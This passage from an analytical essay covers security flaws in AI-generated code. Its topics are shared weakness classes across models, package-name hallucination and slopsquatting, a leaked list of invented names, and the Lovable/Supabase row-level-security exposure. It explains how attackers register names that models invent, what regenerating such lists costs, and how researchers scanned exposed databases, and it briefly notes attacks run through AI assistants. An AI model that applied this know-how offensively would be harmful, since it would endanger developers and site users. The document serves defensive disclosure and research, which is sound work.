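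Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) measure the overlap more clearly in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*. They ran eight models on 1,071 Python tasks designed to invite 21 types of weakness, scanned the results with CodeQL, and listed each model's ten most frequent types. The eight lists together contained only 11 types, and identical lists would have contained ten. Lists drawn at random from the 21 types would together have covered nearly all of them. The models differed in how often they went wrong, with 9.8% to 18.0% of their programs containing vulnerable code. These models are now old. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) found a similar pattern in C and C++, with unchecked return values and buffer errors frequent in the output of every model tested.

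### Why the overlap looks larger in some studies

Two models are more likely to share a class of flaw than an exact flaw. If one model's code hashes passwords with MD5 and another's with SHA-1, both old, fast hash functions, a study that counts classes records the same mistake twice, while a study that compares code records two different mistakes. Counting classes is enough for deciding what to teach programmers or models, but an attacker who wants one exploit to work everywhere needs the programs to match more closely. Such matches do occur across models. For example, five models invented some of the same package names.

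The checking tool also limits what a study can find. A scanner with rules for 30 flaws can report only those 30, whichever model wrote the code, which makes the models look alike. Kahn and Hastings asked their AI reviewer for "common security vulnerabilities", which invited it to name the best-known classes. The checker also affects the measured rates. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which used both CodeQL and GPT-4o as checkers, puts the share of vulnerable programs from seven products at 73% or more. Yan and colleagues used CodeQL alone and found at most 44% for any model on any of their three sets of tasks. The two studies also used different tasks, so the extra checker explains only part of the gap.

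A flaw can come from the design that the prompt specifies. Kahn and Hastings's file-sorting prompt told the models to log every file move in a text file, and one of the 17 classes was logging sensitive file names in readable form. Their website prompt asked for a script that opens whatever address the user supplies, and none of the three scripts restricted the address. A programmer who followed the same instructions could easily have made the same mistakes. The website descriptions that Kordonsky and colleagues used left much more of the back end to the model, so the model's own habits could affect the code more.

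The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a DeepSeek model produced the targeted flaw in 4.2% of its programs on one set of tasks, the second-lowest rate of the eight models, but in 27.3% on another set, the highest rate.

Chance also affects comparisons between models, more so when a study runs each task only once. Flood gave 20 models the same prompts five times at a setting that allows a lot of randomness. In 13.8% of the tests, the code got full marks in one run and none in another. With a single run, as in the nine scripts, a flaw found in only one model's code may be missing from the others' by luck, and a shared flaw may be one that each model usually avoids.

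### Whether models copy flaws from the code they see

Models that work on existing projects read a lot of insecure code. If they copied its flaws, every model working on the same project could repeat the same flaw in its own code, and cleaner training data would not prevent this.

The *SoK* survey of December 2025, by Wu and colleagues, tested whether models copy flaws from code they are shown. It used 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions from a public collection of real flaws, covering 75 types of weakness. The researchers showed six models either a vulnerable function or its repaired version, gave the same instructions with each, and checked whether the new code contained the flaw. Models that saw the vulnerable version reproduced the flaw 1.0% to 5.5% more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other instructions, including one to imitate the pattern shown, gave similar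 results. Repaired examples did not help either. The survey concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from single examples and that the flaws come from entrenched habits.

The result may be more safely described as "no significant effect" than as no effect. The models produced 287 flaws only when they saw the vulnerable code, and about 187 only when they saw the repaired version. The researchers used a test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although each vulnerable function had a repaired version. A paired test would be better at detecting a small difference. The experiment also had no group without an example, so it cannot show whether seeing code of either kind changes what a model writes.

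Pearce and colleagues got a very different result with Copilot in 2021, when a badly written function in the same file made nearly every completion vulnerable. Copilot was continuing an unfinished file that already contained code for almost the same task, whereas the six newer models were writing new functions on request. Either the setting or the age of the tool could explain the difference, and nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

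Wu and colleagues also found that later training unrelated to code can change a model's flaws. They trained versions of a Llama and a Qwen model on online comments. Harmless comments raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 16% relative to the original, and toxic ones by 34%, while the code worked as well as before. Two models that learned from the same public code can therefore develop different flaws, and a company may introduce flaws specific to its own model without noticing.

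### Flaws in published software

Researchers can also study flaws in AI-written code without asking a model to generate code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from published security advisories for real software. For each advisory with a known fix, it traces the affected code back to the commit, or recorded change, that introduced the flaw. It then looks for signs that an AI tool made the commit, such as a signature the tool left. Another AI model checks the result.

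By 24 March 2026, the lab had linked 78 CVEs, 43 of them of high or critical severity, to eight AI tools. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

Dividing the lab's 78 cases by the 46,831 advisories it scanned does not give the share of flaws that AI causes, because the lab could trace only the 24% of advisories, about 11,200, that came with a fix. Many AI-written commits also carry no signature, because people remove it or accept suggestions in an editor that doesn't add one. Hanqing Zhao, one of the lab's researchers, told The Register for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound. He cited OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely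 AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 of its flaws as AI-related. He estimated the true total at 5 to 10 times the lab's count. That estimate depends heavily on projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

Flaws that never get a public identifier are missing altogether. The sign-up page with the weak hash would probably be among them, because the owner of a single website rarely requests a CVE for a flaw in it. Automatic tracing is also unreliable, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), because the tools tend to attribute a flaw to the lines that its fix changed, and the mistake may have entered elsewhere.

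The Radar cannot yet separate the two kinds of monoculture, because it records the tool and one tool may run several models. The tools also worked on different projects, so nobody can tell whether another tool would have made the same mistake in the same place. The Radar's count can't rank the tools by safety either, because a tool that usually signs its work will have more flaws traced to it than one that doesn't. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, combined several detection methods to attribute 850,157 commits to Claude Code, and still treats that number as a minimum.

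The Radar adds little for attackers, because its flaws are already public and each one it traces has a fix. But it depends on the quality of the public record, which has since changed. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's database. Genuine reports have also surged, because companies now use AI models to hunt for bugs. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity or critical CVEs in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. An invented flaw should drop out when the lab looks for the commit behind it, but genuine discoveries will raise the Radar's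 count even if models write no worse code than before.

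## Invented package names and the list that leaked

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have written and published. Python programmers usually get them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads and installs a package by name. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's uploads.

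A package hallucination occurs when a code model recommends a package that does not exist. It does little harm by itself, because the installation fails and the user has to look for the right package. But an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, and the next person who follows the same advice will install that code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a combination of "slop", a dismissive word for poor AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled package names. Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

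An invented package name is useless to an attacker until someone registers it, unlike a weak password hash, which is a flaw in the program whether or not anyone knows about it. But registration is free, and a single registered package can be used against everyone who is told to install that name. A list of names that models often invent is therefore most of what an attacker needs, so such lists are a good test of whether withholding results protects people.

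People install packages whose names were made up by models. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models kept inventing and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated tools that copy or scan new packages probably account for some of the downloads, but Alibaba had also copied the install command into the documentation of one of its projects. In October 2025, Koi Security described PhantomRaven, one of the first large attack campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have since used a similar weakness to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

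### The baseline from 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of package hallucination in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

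Code does not always show which packages to install, because a package can be installed under one name and imported under another. The researchers therefore took names from any install commands in the model's answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would be useful for the task. They then compared all the names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

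The models produced 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were not on the lists. These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence about other companies' models. The percentages are shares of package names, many of which came from the follow-up questions, so they don't mean that one program in five contained an invented package.

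An attacker needs a model to invent the same name again. To measure how often this happens, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The model repeated the name all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. Most of the names therefore either recurred every time or were one-offs.

But these repeat rates apply to identical prompts, and an attacker doesn't know how a victim will word a question. Most of the distinct flaws that Kordonsky and colleagues found appeared under only one wording of a task, and invented names may also depend on wording. In the package-name study, the models produced each invented name only about twice on average, and 81% of the names came from only one model each. Most of the 205,474 names would have been poor choices for an attacker.

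Registries could not have caught most of the invented package names with rules against misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed from every real name by at least six characters.

### What the researchers released and withheld

Spracklen and colleagues committed to publishing their prompts, scripts and generated code, and two retrained models. They withheld the master list of invented names and the detailed results of each test, but offered to share them with verified researchers on request. They also chose not to register any of the names, even with empty packages. Doing so would have shown whether people install them, but the researchers thought it would mislead users and might break PyPI's terms of service.

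Withholding the list was sensible but gave limited protection. One published script runs the whole experiment on any model and saves the results, so an attacker can produce a new list for a current model. That list would be more useful than the original, because people no longer use many of the models from 2024. The generated code probably also contains some of the withheld names, since about 7% of the output included an install command.

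The researchers informed OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and other developers, and all of them replied that they would take the findings into account for future models. The researchers do not list PyPI or npm among the recipients. Yet a registry can block an invented name for everyone, while a developer can only try to stop its own model from suggesting it.

### A second measurement, two years later

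In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov is an independent researcher who paid for nearly all the work himself. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

Across 199,840 answers, the models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of a model's answers contained at least one invented name. The models rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those answers contain no packages.

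Churilov concludes that the new models are about as prone to inventing packages as the commercial models of 2024, and that there is no longer a gap between the leading open and commercial models. The first conclusion is less certain because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and from the lines of code that load packages. Spracklen and colleagues used the follow-up questions instead of those lines, and a model may invent more names when asked for suggestions. The conclusion about open models depends entirely on DeepSeek V3.2, the only one tested. Many people run much smaller open models on their own computers, and those may still do far worse.

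The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low. The models also worked without tools. An agent that can search a registry may find that a package does not exist, but it may also install whatever it finds there without approval.

### Checking names against the live registries

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists from 2025. Such a list goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a new package, and a model that recommends that package then appears to have invented it. The open testing tool garak can make the same error, according to its documentation. Its default PyPI list dates from December 2021.

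For the fourth version, Churilov started again from 3,445 names that the old method had counted as candidates. Some were fragments of code that the extraction script had mistaken for package names. Others broke the registries' naming rules, so nobody could have registered them. Churilov also removed Python names that looked unfamiliar only because the package is installed under a different name, since the model's code was correct in those cases.

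That left 2,464 names. Churilov looked up each one on the live registry by two methods and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups agreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time when the model wrote the name. 161 packages had already existed in April, so the models had not invented their names. Another 25 were registered after a model invented their names.

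The final count was 2,282 different invented names, about a third fewer than the original candidates. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 in earlier versions to 104. Churilov also found that 127 was wrong even by the old method, which gives 139 on the stored data.

Some errors must remain, because the table that matches packages' installation names to the names used inside programs covers only about 1,157 common cases. A few correct but unusual names probably still count as invented. The extraction script also recognises only the most common install commands and misses names in the others. But an outside reader can now see how Churilov reached each figure, and the corrections made the problem look smaller, whereas a researcher would usually be tempted to overstate it.

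### The names that all five models invent

The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the distinct names the models invented, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times a model wrote an invented name. On average, each shared name appeared 26 times, while each of the others appeared fewer than two times. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a common name has more chances to appear in every model's answers. Whatever the reason, an attacker who registered a single shared name could reach users of all five models.

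Just over half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of them from tutorials that refer to a package informally, and produced others by applying naming conventions too widely.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed them to a bug-bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws in a company's own products and has no obvious place for such a list. Socket could assess the npm names but could not block them on the registry.

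Both recipients found that attackers could use only part of the list. PyPI's team replied that 41 of the disclosed names were open to registration, and that its list of prohibited names and its rules on similar spellings blocked the rest. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open. Of the other six, four belonged to a section of npm that only one organisation can publish in, and two were already taken. Churilov later checked the live registries and confirmed that the models had not invented those two.

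### How the list became public

Churilov had intended to give the recipients time to act before publishing anything, but accidentally added the list to the study's public code repository the day after sending it to them. A copy also went into an open archive on Zenodo, a site where researchers store data, and people downloaded it 20 times.

Churilov noticed the mistake on 23 July and told Socket. In August, Churilov deleted the folder from the current version of the repository, but anyone could still retrieve the list from earlier versions. The Zenodo copy also stayed open. On 7 November, Churilov removed the list from the repository's full history, restricted access to the archived files and asked GitHub to delete its cached copies. By then someone else had made a public copy of the repository, and that copy still contains the list.

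PyPI's security team did not hear about the exposure until 7 November, more than three months after Churilov discovered it. This delay is harder to excuse than the original slip, because PyPI could have blocked the remaining names in July but had no reason to hurry while it believed the list was private.

Churilov had also published some of the names on purpose. The first version of the paper printed ten names in May, 17 days after the private report, and the second version added more in June. Thirteen of the printed names are still in the corrected set of 104.

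### Testing whether publication attracts registrations

The accident created a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control produce groups to compare. One group of names had become public and the others had not. If publication helps attackers, someone should have registered more of the public names than of the others.

Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test on 7 November, before looking up any name on the live registries. This guards against choosing a comparison for its result, but readers have to trust the dates because Churilov stored the plan in a private repository. The published group was the 104 shared names. Churilov mainly compared these with the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented, assuming they would be about as attractive to an attacker. The test compared only names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published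 names and 101 unpublished ones.

| Comparison | First group registered | Second group registered | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: published names against similar unpublished names | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 | −2.0 (−6.9 to +2.5) |
| All published names against all unpublished names | 1 of 104 | 24 of 2,178 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +4.2) |
| Names printed in the paper against names only in the leaked list | 1 of 13 | 0 of 91 | +7.7 (+0.2 to +33.3) |

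About 1% of the names in each full group had an owner after six months. Churilov reports no detectable effect of publication and notes that the interval for the main test excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points.

The usual rate is only about 1%, so an increase of 2.5 points would raise it to 3.5%. The result is therefore compatible with publication more than tripling the risk. If each name had a 1% chance of attracting a registration, there would be about a 42% chance that nobody registered any of 87 names. If publication doubled the rate to 2%, that chance would still be about 17%. By Churilov's own calculation, the study could reliably detect an increase from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%.

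The published names had also gone to PyPI and Socket, while the unpublished ones had gone to nobody. If PyPI or Socket watched or blocked the names they received, that could have hidden an effect of the leak. The paper does not record any such blocking, but by the recipients' own counts, existing rules already prevented outsiders from registering at least 51 of the 104 published names. This makes the absence of registrations less reassuring. The same rules may have protected many of the unpublished names too, but nobody has checked. Another difference between the groups could have exaggerated an effect of the leak, because five models invented each published name and only four invented each unpublished one, which should make the published names slightly more attractive to attackers.

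The leaked list also got little exposure, because it was in a file in a little-known repository. Few people downloaded the archive, and perhaps no attacker ever saw the list. A ranked list on a popular security site, with an explanation of how to use it, might have a very different effect. The 13 names that Churilov printed in the paper were easier to find, and someone registered one of them 47 days after the paper appeared. This is a single case, and the package was empty, so whoever registered it may have been a defender or just curious.

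It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One package on npm contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was a placeholder whose owner said it reserved the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. Some may be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same plausible name as a model. Checking a third group of names, equally plausible but never suggested by a model, would have shown how often that happens.

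The experiment makes it unlikely that attackers quickly register most of the names on any list that becomes public, but it provides much less support for the claim that publishing such a list is safe.

### Names that once carried malware

At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced each malicious package with a placeholder. The other ten were on PyPI, which had deleted the packages.

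Attackers may have chosen some of these names because earlier models invented them. The models may also have learned the names from web pages or code that mentioned the malicious packages while they were still available, in which case the models are repeating the names rather than inventing them. Spracklen and colleagues found that deleted packages explained less than 1% of the invented names in 2024, so deleted packages are unlikely to be a major source of package hallucinations in general.

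The two registries' ways of removing malware leave different risks. Replacing a package with a placeholder keeps the name occupied, so another attacker cannot take it and a user who follows the model's advice gets a harmless package. Deleting a package protects users only if the registry also blocks reuse of the name. Otherwise a second attacker can register a name that models already recommend and that has fooled people before.

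### Checking that a package exists

Programmers are usually advised to check that a package exists before installing it. This check catches only unregistered names, which would fail to install anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check succeeds. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this an illusion of verification and point out that an attacker can also write convincing documentation for the package.

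*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) studied small models that people can run themselves. The detector flagged 179 suggestions, and half were names that already existed on PyPI. These packages were not necessarily malicious, because the detector judged packages mainly by whether PyPI listed a maintainer and a link to their source code, and PyPI's public data usually shows no maintainer even for good packages. Raj and Sahu did not examine all the packages by hand. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the study's examples and found them all on PyPI. One was an old package with an entirely different purpose, which its author had last updated in 2012.

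A programmer therefore has to check whether a package is the right one, which takes longer than checking whether it exists. Companies can do this check once for all their programmers by allowing installation only from a list of approved packages. Individuals who build a small tool with a chatbot's help are unlikely to have such a list.

### Blocking names at the registry

A registry can remove the risk from an invented package name by refusing to let anyone register it. A user who tries to install the package then gets an error instead of an attacker's code. The protection doesn't require the cooperation of any AI company, and it works whichever model suggested the name, including old models and downloaded copies.

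Blocking works best for a short list of common names. If PyPI and npm blocked the 104 shared names, that would cover 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's test, though probably a smaller share on new questions. Blocking all 205,474 names from the 2024 study would be much harder to justify, because models rarely repeated most of them and many are names that an honest developer might want to use. Registries would also need new lists as models change.

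Some volunteers have tried to protect users by registering names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on a Python forum, one of them said they had registered many names with the same prefix before attackers could. Another participant, who did not speak for PyPI, replied that this broke PyPI's terms and that the volunteers should ask PyPI to prohibit the names. Another objection was that honest developers would now need the volunteers' permission to use a name with that prefix. A registry has the authority to prohibit names, and it can release one if a legitimate project needs it.

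It therefore makes sense to report names like these privately to the registry first. The registry can act within days, and the report can become public once it has blocked the names. But this requires a working address for reports, and npm did not offer Churilov one.

### Withholding the list or sharing it privately

Withholding the names makes attackers do some work, but one with modest skills could use the public scripts to replace the missing list cheaply. Churilov estimates that querying all five models cost about $1,160, but DeepSeek V3.2 answered nearly 40,000 prompts for $11.11. An attacker who wanted to know which names several models share would have to pay for several models.

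Researchers also differ in what they withhold. Raj and Sahu published their complete log, including the names their detector had flagged. If some research groups publish everything, a group that withholds names protects only those that appear in no other group's results.

Secrecy hinders defenders. A company cannot search its code and documentation for names it has never seen, and outside researchers cannot check whether the names are invented. The earlier versions of Churilov's list contained 26 names that came from correct code. Someone who knew those packages could have spotted the mistake quickly.

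Private sharing partly avoids this drawback, as Churilov's report shows. Socket identified names that were already taken and PyPI's team worked out how many remained open, and neither needed the list to be public. Churilov now publishes the code, the plan for the experiment and the overall results, but no invented name that an outsider could register. Verified researchers can ask for the database of raw answers by email, as they can for the list from 2024. But private sharing relies on the person who keeps the data to protect it. The leak came from Churilov's repository, and earlier versions of the paper said that the raw answers were in an access-controlled archive when they were not.

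The experiment gives little reason to abandon this caution for unblocked names. Publishing them may raise the risk only slightly, but users gain almost nothing from seeing a name that a registry could block. The case for publishing is stronger if a registry has received the list and failed to act within an agreed period, because companies would then need the names to protect themselves.

### Retraining the models

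Developers can also train a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on answers that contained only real packages. One model's rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved in a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. The other model lost less coding ability but still invented about 10% of the packages it named. Giving the models a list of relevant real packages with each question helped less but did not require changing the models.

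*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) reduced the damage with a more selective method. The model writes answers, and a program checks each package name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the answer close to what the original model would have written. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

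On a small DeepSeek model, this lowered the rate from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on programming tests rose slightly. On a larger one, the rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the programming score dropped by about four points. The researchers trained on only 20 tasks, chosen because they produced many invented package names, and tested on rewordings of the same 20. The results therefore show that the method still works when those tasks are reworded, but not how well it works on unrelated tasks. Nobody has yet reported testing it on a leading commercial model.

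Retraining also cannot guarantee that a model will never invent a package, as *PackMonitor* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a program that blocks invented names while the model is writing. Both approaches need a list of real packages, but a registry's list also includes packages that attackers have published. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer collects the list, training would reward the model for recommending the malicious package. Churilov's results suggest that this would affect only about one invented name in a hundred over six months. A developer can lower the risk further by leaving out very new packages, but the model would then be slower to recommend good ones.

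## The Lovable case and who must fix a generated flaw

PyPI can block an invented package name for everyone, but nobody can do the same for a flaw in thousands of separately owned websites. In March 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low, who both worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found such a flaw in websites made with Lovable, a Swedish product that turns a plain-language description into a working web application. They and Lovable disagreed about who had to fix it.

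Many of Lovable's customers have never programmed. They describe what they want, try out the result and ask for changes, usually without reading the code. This way of working is called vibe coding.

### A database that any visitor can query

On a conventional website, the visitor's browser sends a request to a server, where code checks what that visitor may see and fetches it from the database. The Lovable applications in this case left out this server code, so the browser queried the database directly. The customer connected the database to the application, and it usually came from Supabase, a company that provides ready-made databases and login systems.

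The browser needs a key to query the database. Every visitor receives the same key as part of the page, so it cannot be secret, and Supabase does not intend it to be. The protection has to come from row-level security, a feature of PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses. Its rules determine which rows, or records, of a database table each user may read or change. In a to-do application, for example, a rule can let people read only the rows that carry their own user number.

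If nobody turns on row-level security for a table, anyone with the public key may be able to read the whole table, and sometimes change it. The application looks the same either way because its own pages request only the rows they need, so it passes every functional test, just as the sign-up page with the weak hash does.

Turning the feature on is not enough, because a rule can still let everybody read everything. The rules also apply to whole rows. Palmer's advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) points out that if a row holds both a public username and payment details, anyone allowed to read the username can also read the payment details. To prevent this, the owner has to move the payment details to a separate table.

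Even professionals find it difficult to set up direct database access correctly. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who said the odds of doing so were "extremely low" and recommended keeping a server in front of the database.

### From one website to 170

On 20 March 2025, Palmer was examining Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He altered a query his browser sent and obtained the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He reported this publicly on X. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

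The next day, Palmer and Low checked whether other sites had the same flaw. Lovable's showcase of customer projects itself lacked row-level security, so they could get the full list of projects from it. They wrote a script that visited each project's home page, noted which database addresses the page contacted and tested whether those addresses would return more data than the page had requested. The script found 303 inadequately protected endpoints, which are addresses where a program answers requests, in 170 of 1,645 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services, which a thief could use at the owner's expense.

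The 10.3% covers only projects in a showcase, so it is not an estimate for all Lovable applications. Owners may have taken more care over these projects, but the projects were probably also more likely to have a database and real users. The script looked only at home pages and never logged in, so it must have missed some exposed data. But some of the 303 endpoints may have held data that was meant to be public.

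The showcase also revealed which applications Lovable had written, which attackers using the Feature-Security Table would otherwise have to find out themselves. Anyone who knew about Lovable's weakness therefore had a list of applications to try it on.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, by his account, never sent a substantive reply. On 14 April, an engineer at another company posted on X that he had got into several showcased sites in 47 minutes and found home addresses and personal debts. The same day, the Replit researchers sent a formal report to Lovable and Supabase and said they would publish after 45 days.

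On 24 April, Lovable released a security scan for its customers' projects. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. A month later, the researchers looked at Linkable again. Someone had changed its protection, but they could still read its data without logging in. They could also add a record and mark it as paid without paying. Palmer says that a Lovable employee was maintaining the site at the time.

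The researchers published their findings on 29 May, 69 days after the first email. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-48757. The main record gives its publication date as 30 May, while the US government's copy, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), gives 29 May, probably because of the time difference.

Palmer and his colleagues published repair instructions but withheld their scripts and the names of the 170 projects. They still explained the attack in general terms, and the catalogue entry links to a page that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, labels as an exploit, according to the full GCVE record (2025). These disclosures probably added little risk, since the other engineer had already advertised the flaw. Their earlier conduct is easier to criticise. Palmer posted about Linkable before he wrote to Lovable privately, and adding a record to a live site goes further than reading from it. Tests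 on live applications can also get researchers into legal trouble.

### Who is responsible for the customer's data

The CVE entry attributes the flaw to an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable, but notes that the supplier disputes this because "each individual customer of the Lovable platform accepts a responsibility" for protecting the application's data. The supplier seems to have objected after publication. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Croatian copy last updated on 30 May, does not include the objection, and the main record last changed in August. The label "disputed" means only that the parties disagree, not that the catalogue has judged who is right.

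The best argument for Lovable is that only the customer knows who should see the data. A restaurant wants strangers to read its menu but not its orders, and both may be tables in the same database. A generator cannot always infer from a short description which tables are private. The database is also in the customer's own account with another company. Albergotti notes that, since the early days of the web, the law has held online services responsible for their own security, rather than the makers of the tools used to build them. Lovable had warned its users that a badly configured Supabase database could expose data, and recommended a human security review for anything sensitive.

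Lovable also argues that the problem extends well beyond its own product. The security company UpGuard examined about 300,000 web addresses that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with readable content. More than half appeared to contain personal data. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports UpGuard's caution that not all of these systems were made with AI. One of the exposed systems, a Canadian immigration service, stored 884 passwords as plain text, which is less secure than even a weak hash.

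Supabase's default settings contributed to the problem. According to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026), Supabase turned row-level security on by default for tables that people create in its graphical editor, but not for tables that a program creates. Coding agents create tables the second way. Origo adds that Supabase changed its system in 2026 to make accidental exposure of new databases less likely.

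The case against Lovable starts with its design. Its applications let the browser query the database directly, so protecting the data depended on rules that many customers had never heard of. A restaurant owner can know that orders are private without knowing that a database table needs a rule to keep them private. Lovable's marketing made this worse by telling users in April 2025 that a site built with its product was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would help them keep their apps secure even if they knew nothing about security. It is hard to justify holding customers responsible for a technical setting after making them that promise.

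The strongest evidence against Lovable is that the flaw appeared in its own showcase and in a site that one of its employees maintained. If people at Lovable missed it, having a beginner formally accept responsibility offers very little protection.

Palmer's employer, Replit, had a commercial interest in the finding, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, used it to criticise Lovable in public. Palmer named his employer in his first email, and the other engineer's discovery supports his evidence. But Replit's interest may have affected his choice of company to scan. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that a later study by the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Replit as well as Lovable, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Most of the rest may be ordinary public pages, so the total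 is a poor measure of security.

In 2025, Masad said novices could not be expected to audit low-level security settings. A year later, Replit was among the companies that responded to the Red Access findings by blaming users, according to Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* (2026).

A fair division of responsibility would follow what each side knows and controls. The companies that make the generator and the database set the default access to a new table, so they should keep it closed until someone opens it. The owner knows which data strangers should see, and should decide what to open. Even a beginner will notice a table that is wrongly closed, because part of the site stops working, but a table that is wrongly open shows no sign of a problem. The usual Python library for signed tokens prevents mistakes in a similar way, by stopping until the programmer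 makes a choice.

A safe default would not prevent every leak. A beginner whose page comes up empty may ask the model to make it work, and the model may write a rule that admits everyone. UpGuard found databases where row-level security was on but the rules were badly written. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported that an education app from Lovable's showcase had a reversed access check, which blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. The app exposed the records of more than 18,000 users, according to TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* (2026). Lovable replied that every project includes a free security scan and that developers decide whether to act on the results. A scan that checks only whether a rule exists would miss a mistake like this.

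The CVE entry therefore seems justified as a criticism of Lovable's applications as generated. Lovable's objection is stronger when it comes to repair, because the company could not have secured every existing application without help from the applications' owners.

### A flaw in Lovable's own platform

In 2026, Lovable had a security failure that was entirely its own responsibility to fix. The company stores each project's source code and the conversation in which the customer described the project. Projects on the free plan were at first public by default, which let other Lovable users read both the code and the conversation. Many customers thought "public" meant only that visitors could see the finished site.

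According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), the company closed off this access in March 2025 and made all new projects private by default that November. On 3 February 2026, a change to its systems accidentally restored the access, so any Lovable user with a link to a public project could again read its code and conversation. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into these conversations.

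Lovable receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other businesses. The first report about this flaw arrived on 22 February. HackerOne's staff closed it and several later reports without passing them on, because Lovable's instructions still said that conversations were meant to be open. A researcher made the flaw public on 20 April, and Lovable fixed it within two hours.

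Lovable first denied that it had suffered a data breach and blamed unclear documentation, Sifted reported. Two days later, the company called that reaction dismissive, accepted responsibility for the outdated instructions and thanked the researchers.

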